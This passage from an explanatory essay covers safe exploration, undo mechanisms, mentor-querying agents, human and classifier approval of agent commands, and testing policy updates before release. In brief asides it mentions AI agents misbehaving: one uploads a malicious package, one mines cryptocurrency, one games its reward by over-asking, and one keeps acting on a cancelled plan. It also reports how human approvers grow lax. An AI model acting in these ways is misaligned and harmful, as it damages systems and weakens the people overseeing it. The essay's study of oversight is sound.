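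Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human overseer back whenever the agent's behaviour starts to shift, or having the system request oversight when it encounters unfamiliar situations. The first option would require a lot of human oversight for a system that learns quickly from live data. For Composer, an oversight period as long as the one in the Atari experiments would take up nine-tenths of each five-hour release cycle.

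## Preferring actions that can be undone

A blocker needs examples or a description of every kind of harm. An agent needs less information in advance if it explores only where it can very probably return to its starting point. The server agent could then try an unfamiliar setting without evidence that it is a good one, as long as it can change the setting back.

### A way home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a constraint. Suppose a person may recall the agent at any moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

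P(the return policy gets the agent home from wherever the recall finds it) ≥ δ

The probability of a safe return accounts for chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. If the required minimum, δ, is 0.98, a robot helicopter learning to fly must have at least a 98 per cent chance of landing safely whenever the experimenters end the flight. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent follows the one with the largest exploration bonus. Most exploration algorithms have no such condition because they assume that the agent can always return.

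The agent must also know the way back. Suppose it can enter a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and can't tell them apart. A safe way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing it. Safety also depends on the whole plan. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the same first move begins both a fairly safe plan and one that always ends in a trap, so no list of safe moves could distinguish the two plans.

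Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The proof turns 3SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-hard, into a map. The agent's way home passes through a series of junctions with three doors each, and each door opens only if a certain yes-or-no question about the world has the right answer. The same question can control several doors, and the agent doesn't know the answers. It has some chance of getting home only if one combination of answers opens at least one door at every junction, and finding such a combination is the same as solving the 3SAT problem.

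Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve an easier problem with a stricter condition. They replace all the possible worlds with a single average one and subtract a penalty from the chance of return for every uncertain step. In their terrain tests, a climb that is possible with probability p has a penalty of 2p(1 − p) per attempt. Suppose the only way home is a slope that has a 0.8 probability of being climbable. In the average world, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can keep trying, so it needs 1.25 attempts on average, with a total penalty of 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.4. The method therefore estimates a 60 per cent chance of return, when the true chance is 80 per cent. It never underestimates the risk of failure, but here its estimate is twice the true risk.

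The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best such estimate from every state. It then finds the exploration policy that earns the highest bonus while meeting the limit. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
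|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater.

The constraint is weaker over a long mission than it looks. In the published algorithm, the agent replans after every step and treats its current position as home, so each plan gets a new 2 per cent allowance. The constraint also covers only whether the agent gets back, so a rover that crushes another instrument on the way can still satisfy it.

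*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, for environments without randomness. Its agent starts from a set of safe states and cautiously expands it, much as SafeOpt does.

### Learning to return

Unlike the Mars rover, which had a rough map from orbit, an agent without a map can learn the way back while it learns its task. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy that attempts the task together with a reset policy that returns to the start. Before each action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the estimated probability of getting back, ignoring discounting. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent drops the proposed action and the reset policy takes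 over. If the reset policy keeps failing, a person has to restore the environment (a hard reset).

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, comparing it with ordinary training, which resets after every attempt. A robot arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. A running robot on a 14-metre cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a substantially higher reward, because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom. The method needed several value networks to judge unfamiliar states. With only one, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn and still needed many hard resets.

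Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must still get stuck before it learns what to avoid. Their method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether a block has slid out of reach or a wine glass has broken.

Even an accurate warning may come too late. *REVERSAL-BENCH* tested a shield that takes over when it estimates that the agent's chance of getting back is too low. In the task where a hazard pulls the agent inward, the shield cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63 per cent to zero with the hazard at a quarter of full scale, and from 85 to 21 per cent at half scale, but only from 93 to 91 per cent at full scale. A shield with perfect information about which states were recoverable always kept the agent out of the trap, so better estimates would have helped.

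In a second task, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. Given one cube that would fall and one that would not, the learned estimate ranked them correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Yet in one of the harder settings, 95 per cent of cubes fell with or without the shield. Even perfect information made no difference, because the arm could not reach round to stop a cube that was already sliding.

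### Inferring irreversibility from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) presents a way to detect irreversible changes from records of past events. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a dropped glass, which is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, whereas a bouncing rubber ball moves repeatedly between high and low, so either position can come first. The method trains a neural network to predict which of two shuffled moments from the same record came first. The change between them is probably irreversible if the network predicts the order with near certainty, and probably reversible if it does no better than chance.

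φ̄ is the estimated probability that the original state comes after the new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that its ideal value is at least half the probability that the agent's current policy will return to the original state. If that ideal value is 0.05, the current policy has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning, although another policy might be more likely to.

An agent can use the estimate of reversibility as a penalty, which discourages irreversible actions, or as a filter, which rejects them and makes the policy choose again. In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, a policy that moved at random, with a filter threshold of 0.4, kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while the best ordinary learner managed 2,801. In another test, an agent had to cross a field without trampling the grass beside a stone path. With the filter, it learned more slowly but never stepped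 on the grass.

These clean records exclude the data used to train the filter, just as the safety layer's record excluded its training data. The filter for the pole learned from random play, in which the pole stayed up for only about 20 steps on average. A live system would need a source of similar failure data.

The puzzle game Sokoban shows why a penalty can be better than a filter. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, and about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible. Some reversible actions are hard to recognise, such as a push against a wall that takes 17 actions to undo. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible action. A learner with the penalty solved nearly all of 1,000 levels, whereas a perfect filter would have made about half of them impossible.

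The order of events can also be a misleading sign of whether an action can be undone. If engineers always test a service before restarting it, the order looks irreversible even though they could restart it first. If staff have always restored deleted files from backups, deletion looks reversible in the records even after the backups have stopped. *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that the network compares only events within a fixed time window, so it misses returns to an earlier state that take longer. *REVERSAL-BENCH* adds that an object lying still looks the same forwards and backwards in time, so the network can't distinguish an object at rest from one that is lost for good.

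### Calling for help when stuck

An agent in a trap cannot get out without outside intervention. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to notice when they are stuck and ask for help. Their method, PAINT, uses a person's labels to train a classifier that recognises irreversible states. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the first. With binary search, this takes about 17 checks for a record of 100,000 steps.

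During training, PAINT gives actions that lead to irreversible states a lower value than any alternative. The agent requests a reset when a classifier estimates a less than 50 per cent chance that its current state is reversible.

| Simulated task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | Every 500 steps in any case | 3,260 for 200,000 states |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it out of bounds | 80 | 1,021 |
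| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running robot | Landing on its back | About 750 | 8,748 for 3 million states |

PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods, including *Leave no Trace*. But it calls for help when its classifier indicates that it is already in an irreversible state, so the method works only where a person can repair the harm, for example by picking up a mug, and not where the harm is permanent, as when the last backup is deleted. In the maze, the agent took random actions after detecting that it was stuck, which gave the classifier more examples and improved learning. Random actions at that point would be especially risky on live servers. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may considerably delay the call for help.

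### Undo for software agents

Undoing an action is often easier in software, because computers can copy data exactly. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can judge the result of an agent's action more easily than they can check its code beforehand. Their system carries out the action, shows the user the result and offers to undo the action.

GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. In the first, the language model writes a reverse command for each command, and GoEX tests the pair in an isolated environment, on a small imitation database that the model also writes. In the second, GoEX makes the change inside a transaction, a standard database feature that keeps changes provisional until the user commits them. Rolling back the transaction reliably restores the earlier data, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open.

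The model's reverse commands have no such guarantee. For commands to outside services, GoEX records whether each reversal worked, aiming to limit the model to one mistake. Even one mistake can be catastrophic if it destroys the last backup. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to commands whose reversals they have supplied.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone. GoEX limits the damage such actions can do by withholding credentials the task doesn't need, so an agent sending a chat message gets no access to the user's bank. Patil and colleagues also recommend dry runs, which preview what a command would do without carrying it out.

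Later systems hold back actions that have effects outside the agent's workspace. *Cordon* (2026) lets the agent roll back changes to local files, but delays or audits messages and network requests. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) releases irreversible effects only when a whole group of actions is ready to commit. It recovered more cleanly from deliberate faults and added only microseconds of overhead, but it can hold back an irreversible action only if someone has classified that action correctly.

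Undo can also help an agent explore. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files at every decision. When the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 33.7 per cent when they could only continue from their current state. Both did better with AgentRewind than they did this way, when they restarted from the beginning, or when another model checked each action for safety. However, AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace and can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services.

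Restoring the agent itself can be difficult too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's context as always reversible, because a program can delete the latest text. But language models keep a cache of calculations from the text they have read, and *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that if this cache survives the deletion, the agent can keep acting on a cancelled plan.

### Migrating a customer database

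Suppose the server agent has to move a shop's customer database to a new system:

| Step | How to undo it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the database to the new system | Delete the copy | Any time, unless the data have leaked |
| 2. Convert phone numbers in the copy to a new format | Roll back the transaction, or copy the numbers again | While the old database or its backup exists |
| 3. Direct shoppers to the new database | Direct them back to the old one | Easily for a few minutes; later, only after copying new orders back |
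| 4. Retry payments that failed during the switch | Refund them | Weeks, but a refund may not cover a customer's overdraft fees |
| 5. Email customers about the change | None | Not applicable |
| 6. Delete the old database | Restore the last backup | 30 days |

If staff discover a fault six hours after step 3, and orders arrive at 200 an hour, 1,200 orders will exist only in the new database. Restoring a snapshot from before the switch would remove the fault but also delete those orders. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested recovery methods on this kind of problem, in which they had to undo one change while keeping a later, valid one. Full snapshots failed in all 300 cases. Snapshots of only the data that the faulty change had affected worked much better, but they require knowing exactly which data it affected.

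Step 4 can go wrong even if the agent's plan was sound. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) note that a request can time out after the change has gone through, and that data can change after an agent plans but before it acts. An agent that mistakes a timeout for a failure may charge a customer twice.

Rollback can't undo what other people have already seen or suffered. Sending a correction doesn't unsend an email, and returning a robot arm to its starting position doesn't heal the person it hit. Deleting the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded would not have removed it from the outside systems that had already installed it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and reversing external effects as rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) recommends automatic snapshots before destructive local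 actions and human approval for irreversible external ones.

Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Suppose the conversion in step 2 drops the extensions from office phone numbers. The agent can recover them from the old database and, after step 6, from that database's backup. When the backup expires 30 days later, the extensions are gone, even though each step could be undone when the agent took it. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition could rule this out because it applies to whole plans, but only if the designer has included the original phone numbers in the definition of "home".

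The agent may misjudge whether an action can be undone. If one change in 50 is a mistake and the undo fails one time in 100, only one change in 5,000 does lasting harm, as long as the two failures are independent. Often they have the same cause. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may delete it and also skip the backup that would have restored it. A trial on an imitation database could also miss the problem with step 2 if the model that wrote the imitation left out extensions.

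A ban on irreversible actions would leave the migration unfinished, since the shop has to tell its customers and may have a legal duty to delete old data. The agent can instead postpone those steps until it has learned as much as possible from the reversible ones. It could send the customer email to staff first, and keep the old database until the new one has handled a full month of orders and refunds. In the meantime, though, the shop has to pay for two systems and protect two copies of its customers' data.

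## Asking a person when a situation is unfamiliar

The server agent may never discover that a payroll program still reads from the old database once a year, no matter how long it postpones the deletion, but an engineer may already know. If the agent asks the engineer, who acts as its mentor, it learns what to do without the dangerous trial of deleting the database. Answering takes the mentor's time, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

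### Asking unless every hypothesis agrees

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which is to let a mentor act in its place. The agent then sees the mentor's choice and its result. The agent starts with a finite list of equally probable hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves, so the mentor's choices are evidence about the environment.

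The mentor has to be "ε-sane", which means that in every state the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and takes the best long-run action with a probability above ε. For example, an engineer who picks the best operation 20% of the time, and harmless but mediocre ones otherwise, is ε-sane for ε = 0.1.

The agent works in short intervals:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
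2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If the mentor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after every step, using the mentor's choice if it delegated.
4. It strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Suppose the agent has to wipe one of two storage volumes, and one of them holds the only backup. Under hypothesis A, the engineer would wipe volume 2. Under hypothesis B, the engineer would wipe volume 1. The agent draws A and prepares to wipe volume 2, but the engineer would never do that under B, so the action fails the check and the agent delegates the choice to the engineer. The engineer wipes volume 2, which rules out B. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the engineer would sometimes take, and a sane engineer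 never takes an action that leads into a trap.

The agent starts with only ln N nats of uncertainty about which of N hypotheses is true, and each delegation provides at least about ηε nats of information on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε), ignoring constants. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 23,000. The chance of mistakenly ruling out the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9 per cent. A lower η would reduce this risk but raise the bound on delegations.

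With the best settings, the bound on average regret shrinks with the fourth root of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows with the fourth root. A horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the regret bound to a tenth and multiplies the delegations by ten. However, the bound's other factors are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the worst-case bound is of no use until the horizon exceeds about 46 million decisions, or 88 years at one decision a minute, even without its unspecified constant.

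This regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor. However, someone must write down a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

### Asking when there is most to learn

Cohen and colleagues' Mentee agent considers every computable environment and a set of possible mentor policies. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for the next step, the next two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

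In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. An approximation of Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own.

Mentee decides whether to defer to its mentor by how much it could learn, and it has no separate safety check on the actions it takes alone. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction through one of those actions. They also give a reason to learn from a mentor's actions instead of having the mentor block dangerous ones. People may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because they would never think of it, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

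### Borrowing advice from similar cases

Both agents have to calculate probabilities over many possible worlds, which is impractical for a system as complicated as a company's servers. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that advice for one case is nearly right for a similar one.

Their agent has only one goal, which is to avoid catastrophe. At each step t it sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. If μₜ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe at that step, the agent's regret over a whole run is

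∏ μₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(agent's action)

where ∏ means multiplying over all steps. If the mentor's actions would avoid catastrophe throughout with probability 0.99, and the agent's with probability 0.97, regret is 0.02. The agent never observes these probabilities, since people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The assumption about similar cases is called local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′, it requires

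| μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Suppose an engineer cleared the cache when a disk was 81 per cent full, and the agent now has a disk that is 80 per cent full. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the two states is 0.01. With L = 0.5, copying the engineer's action lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the inputs are represented. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a suitable representation would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs an accurate distance to the nearest known case, but it doesn't need to know L or the full representation.

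### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks too rarely is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the range of a single reading into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer which is safe from answers about other sections. The risky action's risk is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges, which keeps the risk within the limit set by L.

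Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It then takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

The proof requires the number of sections to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one, and with a million, L would make the wrong actions so nearly safe that the agent would survive with 88 per cent probability. If the agent asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions as runs get longer, a suitable number of sections exists and regret approaches 1. The result holds even if the agent knows L and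 all the inputs in advance.

This worst case requires a mentor whose policy has thousands of unrelated parts. Human experts often follow simpler rules, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "clear the cache if the disk is more than x per cent full" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule clears the cache at 70 per cent but not at 80.

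The inputs must also be somewhat spread out, because an opponent who could choose each input exactly could keep picking values on which the remaining rules disagree. A stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, allows for such opponents, but even simple threshold rules on a continuous scale don't meet it.

### The algorithm

The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. If the class contains infinitely many policies, the algorithm first picks a finite set that approximates them closely. At each step, it does the following:

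1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor, then reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose the same action. If that case is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the new case.
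4. If the case is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

Step 3 uses only cases with the same action, because a hundred records of engineers restarting a service on a nearly full disk do not show that deleting files there is safe.

Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the harm each time. Regret is at most about the number of mistakes times the largest harm per mistake. Plaut and colleagues choose the settings so that regret approaches zero as runs get longer, while questions become a shrinking share of all decisions. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms and taking L as 1, the bounds are:

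| Input dimensions | Distance that triggers a question | Mistakes | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The bounds worsen quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because similar cases become scarce. Ten stored cases can cover a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes ten billion.

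Even the one-dimensional result requires a lot of supervision. At one decision a minute, 100,000 questions in a million steps is 144 a day. With ten dimensions, the engineer would answer more than 1,000 questions a day, and the guarantee would still allow a 52 per cent chance of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own. According to the same formula, the agent would have to make 10⁴² decisions before it asked about only one in ten, so waiting for it to become independent would not help much. The published regret bound also includes a logarithm, which for a million steps would raise 0.01 to about 0.14.

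These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent may need far fewer questions. But they mean the theorem can't be relied on for a system with hundreds of readings unless a few features capture everything that matters for safety. Regret also measures only the gap between agent and mentor, so an agent that learns from a dangerous mentor can be dangerous and still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

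### Earning reward as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not do anything useful. In a later paper, revised in 2026, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Regret here is the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's.

The proof starts with an ordinary online learner that is given the right answer after every decision, and shows that the learner still works when it gets the answer for only a random sample of decisions. It then adds the distance check, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

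The last stage works because the agent never sees μ, so it behaves the same way for every μ that satisfies local generalization, and the guarantee holds for all of them at once. One such μ can therefore be chosen to represent the probability of moving into particular states, and used to show that the agent visits nearly the same mix of states as the mentor would. The guarantee also limits the remaining loss, which comes from choosing worse actions in those states.

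Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps with one dimension are about 32,000 questions and an average loss of 0.03 points per step, where rewards range from 0 to 1. With ten dimensions, they are about 530,000 questions and 0.53 points. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one needs no list of possible worlds, but it is not guaranteed to ever outperform its mentor. It doesn't use the rewards it receives, so it has no direct way to discover that the mentor's habits are wasteful.

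Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Calculating the finite set of candidate policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to see the complete state of its environment. The distance check is in effect a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. They suggest that starting with existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions. The server agent could begin with two years of engineers' decisions as its stored cases, though these would cover only situations the engineers had faced.

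### Asking after the mistake

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested what happens with an imperfect detector. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and run to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

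The researchers tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Each triggered a request for help when it crossed a threshold set from the training levels. Over 1,000 test levels, asking always improved the score, even when requests were very rare. But the agent usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the misplaced coin, and seldom when it came across the coin.

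Anomaly detectors, which looked for unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network, did somewhat better than the uncertainty measures. Asking at random, with the same number of requests, clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Random requests probably helped because they came earlier in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin. They would be much less useful against a catastrophe that takes a single step. If the server agent asked about a random 10 per cent of its decisions, there would be a 90 per cent chance that it made any given decision about the last backup without asking.

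The researchers also trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask, and both far outperformed every other method, which showed that better timing was possible. The one that was given the game screen asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal activity, and it asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Running right had always been enough in training, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin at all.

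A real agent cannot practise on the unfamiliar situations it will meet later. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. The agent trains without any contact with experts, then must decide when to hand control to an expert in an environment that has changed.

Live learning complicates asking because the reward for it can change during training. Trinh and colleagues did not include a penalty for asking in the reward. If the server agent lost a point for each question, updates could teach it to stop asking. It could also learn to ask too often, as Composer did, if asking kept its score from falling.

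### Tired, slow and mistaken mentors

The theorems assume that the mentor's policy stays the same however often the agent asks. Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that people's answers get worse the more often they are asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to run a command. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

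A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An agent that asked 144 questions a day, or six an hour, would reach 50 requests in a little over eight hours.

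Anthropic's automatic classifier, which blocks commands it judges too risky, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6 per cent. However, the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

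People may give better answers when they are asked fewer, more substantial questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans will have been rejected for style or scope rather than safety, but the rejections show that people do not approve everything by reflex. The form of the question may also matter, because a permission request offers an action that the user can accept with a keystroke, whereas the mentor in the theoretical work chooses the action.

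Self-driving taxis show what happens when many agents need help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet is evidence of how human backup works, whether or not its vehicles learn from live data.

One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software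 fault. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some of the taxis blocked one another, so remote staff might have had to free them in a particular order instead of treating each as a separate case.

Staffing for an average day does not prevent such a backlog. Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles sends one question an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. That keeps 25 assistants busy, so 70 are more than enough at that rate. If a power cut raises the rate to four questions an hour per vehicle, 12,000 arrive each hour and 70 assistants can answer only 8,400. After an hour, a new question waits about 26 minutes. Situations that are unfamiliar to one copy of a policy tend to be unfamiliar to the others, so their questions arrive together.

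A taxi can usually stop while it waits for an answer, though this blocks traffic. The server agent may not be able to wait if a disk will be full in ten minutes and the engineer is asleep. It then needs a safe temporary action that it can take without an answer, such as renting more storage.

Outsiders know little about how well remote assistance works. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports on an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey into seven companies, none of which disclosed how often their assistants step in. All seven told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a vehicle that could always recognise such advice would also need less help. Markey's office (2026) says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on the companies' claim.

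### When the agent does not know that it should ask

More staff and faster answers can't help if the agent never asks. If the server agent's readings leave out the backup schedule, a nearly full disk looks the same whether or not a backup is running. The distance between the two situations is zero, but the safe actions differ, so no value of L can satisfy local generalization. During a backup, the agent finds a perfectly matching stored case from when no backup was running and deletes old files without asking.

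Kosoy's agent can fail in the same way. If none of its hypotheses includes the yearly payroll program, they may all predict that the engineer would delete the old database. The deletion then passes the safety check.

Asking questions at random offers some protection because it does not depend on the agent's confidence. In the one-dimensional example above, Hedge asks about roughly one decision in ten, so it would discover a repeated mistake after about ten occasions on average. That is soon enough for errors that engineers can repair. An irreparable error must be caught the first time, and the chance that Hedge asks then is only about 10 per cent.

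Engineers can instead require the agent to ask a person before any type of action they know is irreversible, however confident the agent is. If the server agent deletes files twice a day, this rule adds only two daily questions, few enough for someone to consider each one properly. The rule would not cover harms that nobody listed, such as ROME's cryptocurrency mining.

The mentor also needs information that the agent lacks. An engineer who sees only the command and the disk reading will probably approve the deletion, for the same reason the agent proposed it. Anthropic strengthened its classifier mainly by giving it more context. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which changes could be lost. A request to delete old files should likewise include the backup schedule and a list of the programs that have read those files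 in the past year.

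## Testing and limiting each update

An engineer can review a single request to delete old files, but one training update can change how the server agent responds in every situation. Reading the new parameters does not reveal which responses have changed, so developers have to test each version as a whole. A cautious release cycle runs as follows:

1. Collect records of the current policy's actions and their results.
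2. Train a candidate policy on some of those records.
3. Use the remaining records to estimate how well the candidate would perform.
4. Put the candidate through a fixed set of tests.
5. Release it to a small share of users or machines.
6. Watch for harm and for results worse than the current policy's.
7. Extend the release, or restore the previous checkpoint.

Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer follows a similar order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader sequence for frontier models, from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal use and then external release.

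### Judging a candidate from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's performance from records that another policy produced. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses these estimates in a rule for releasing updates. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually the baseline's, and an acceptable risk of error δ. The algorithm proposes a new policy only if the records show, with confidence 1 − δ, that it meets the minimum, and otherwise the current policy stays in place.

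The method scales the total reward R of each recorded episode to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by an importance weight:

X = R × the product of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) over the episode

Suppose each episode is a single response to an overload. The old policy restarts the service 80 per cent of the time, earning 0.5, and rents a machine 20 per cent of the time, earning 0.9, so it averages 0.58. The candidate would restart 40 per cent of the time and rent 60 per cent. Each recorded restart therefore has a weight of 0.5 and each rental a weight of 3, so the values of X are 0.25 and 2.7. Over 800 restarts and 200 rentals, X averages 0.74, which is the candidate's true average.

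In practice, an average this high could be luck. The strictest version of the method therefore uses a lower confidence bound from the companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015):

average of X − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here n is the number of test records, s² is the variance of X, and c is a cap that replaces any larger value of X. With δ = 0.05 and c = 2.7, the 1,000 records give a bound of 0.63. This is above 0.58, so the candidate passes. With 200 records in the same proportions, the bound is 0.43 and the candidate fails.

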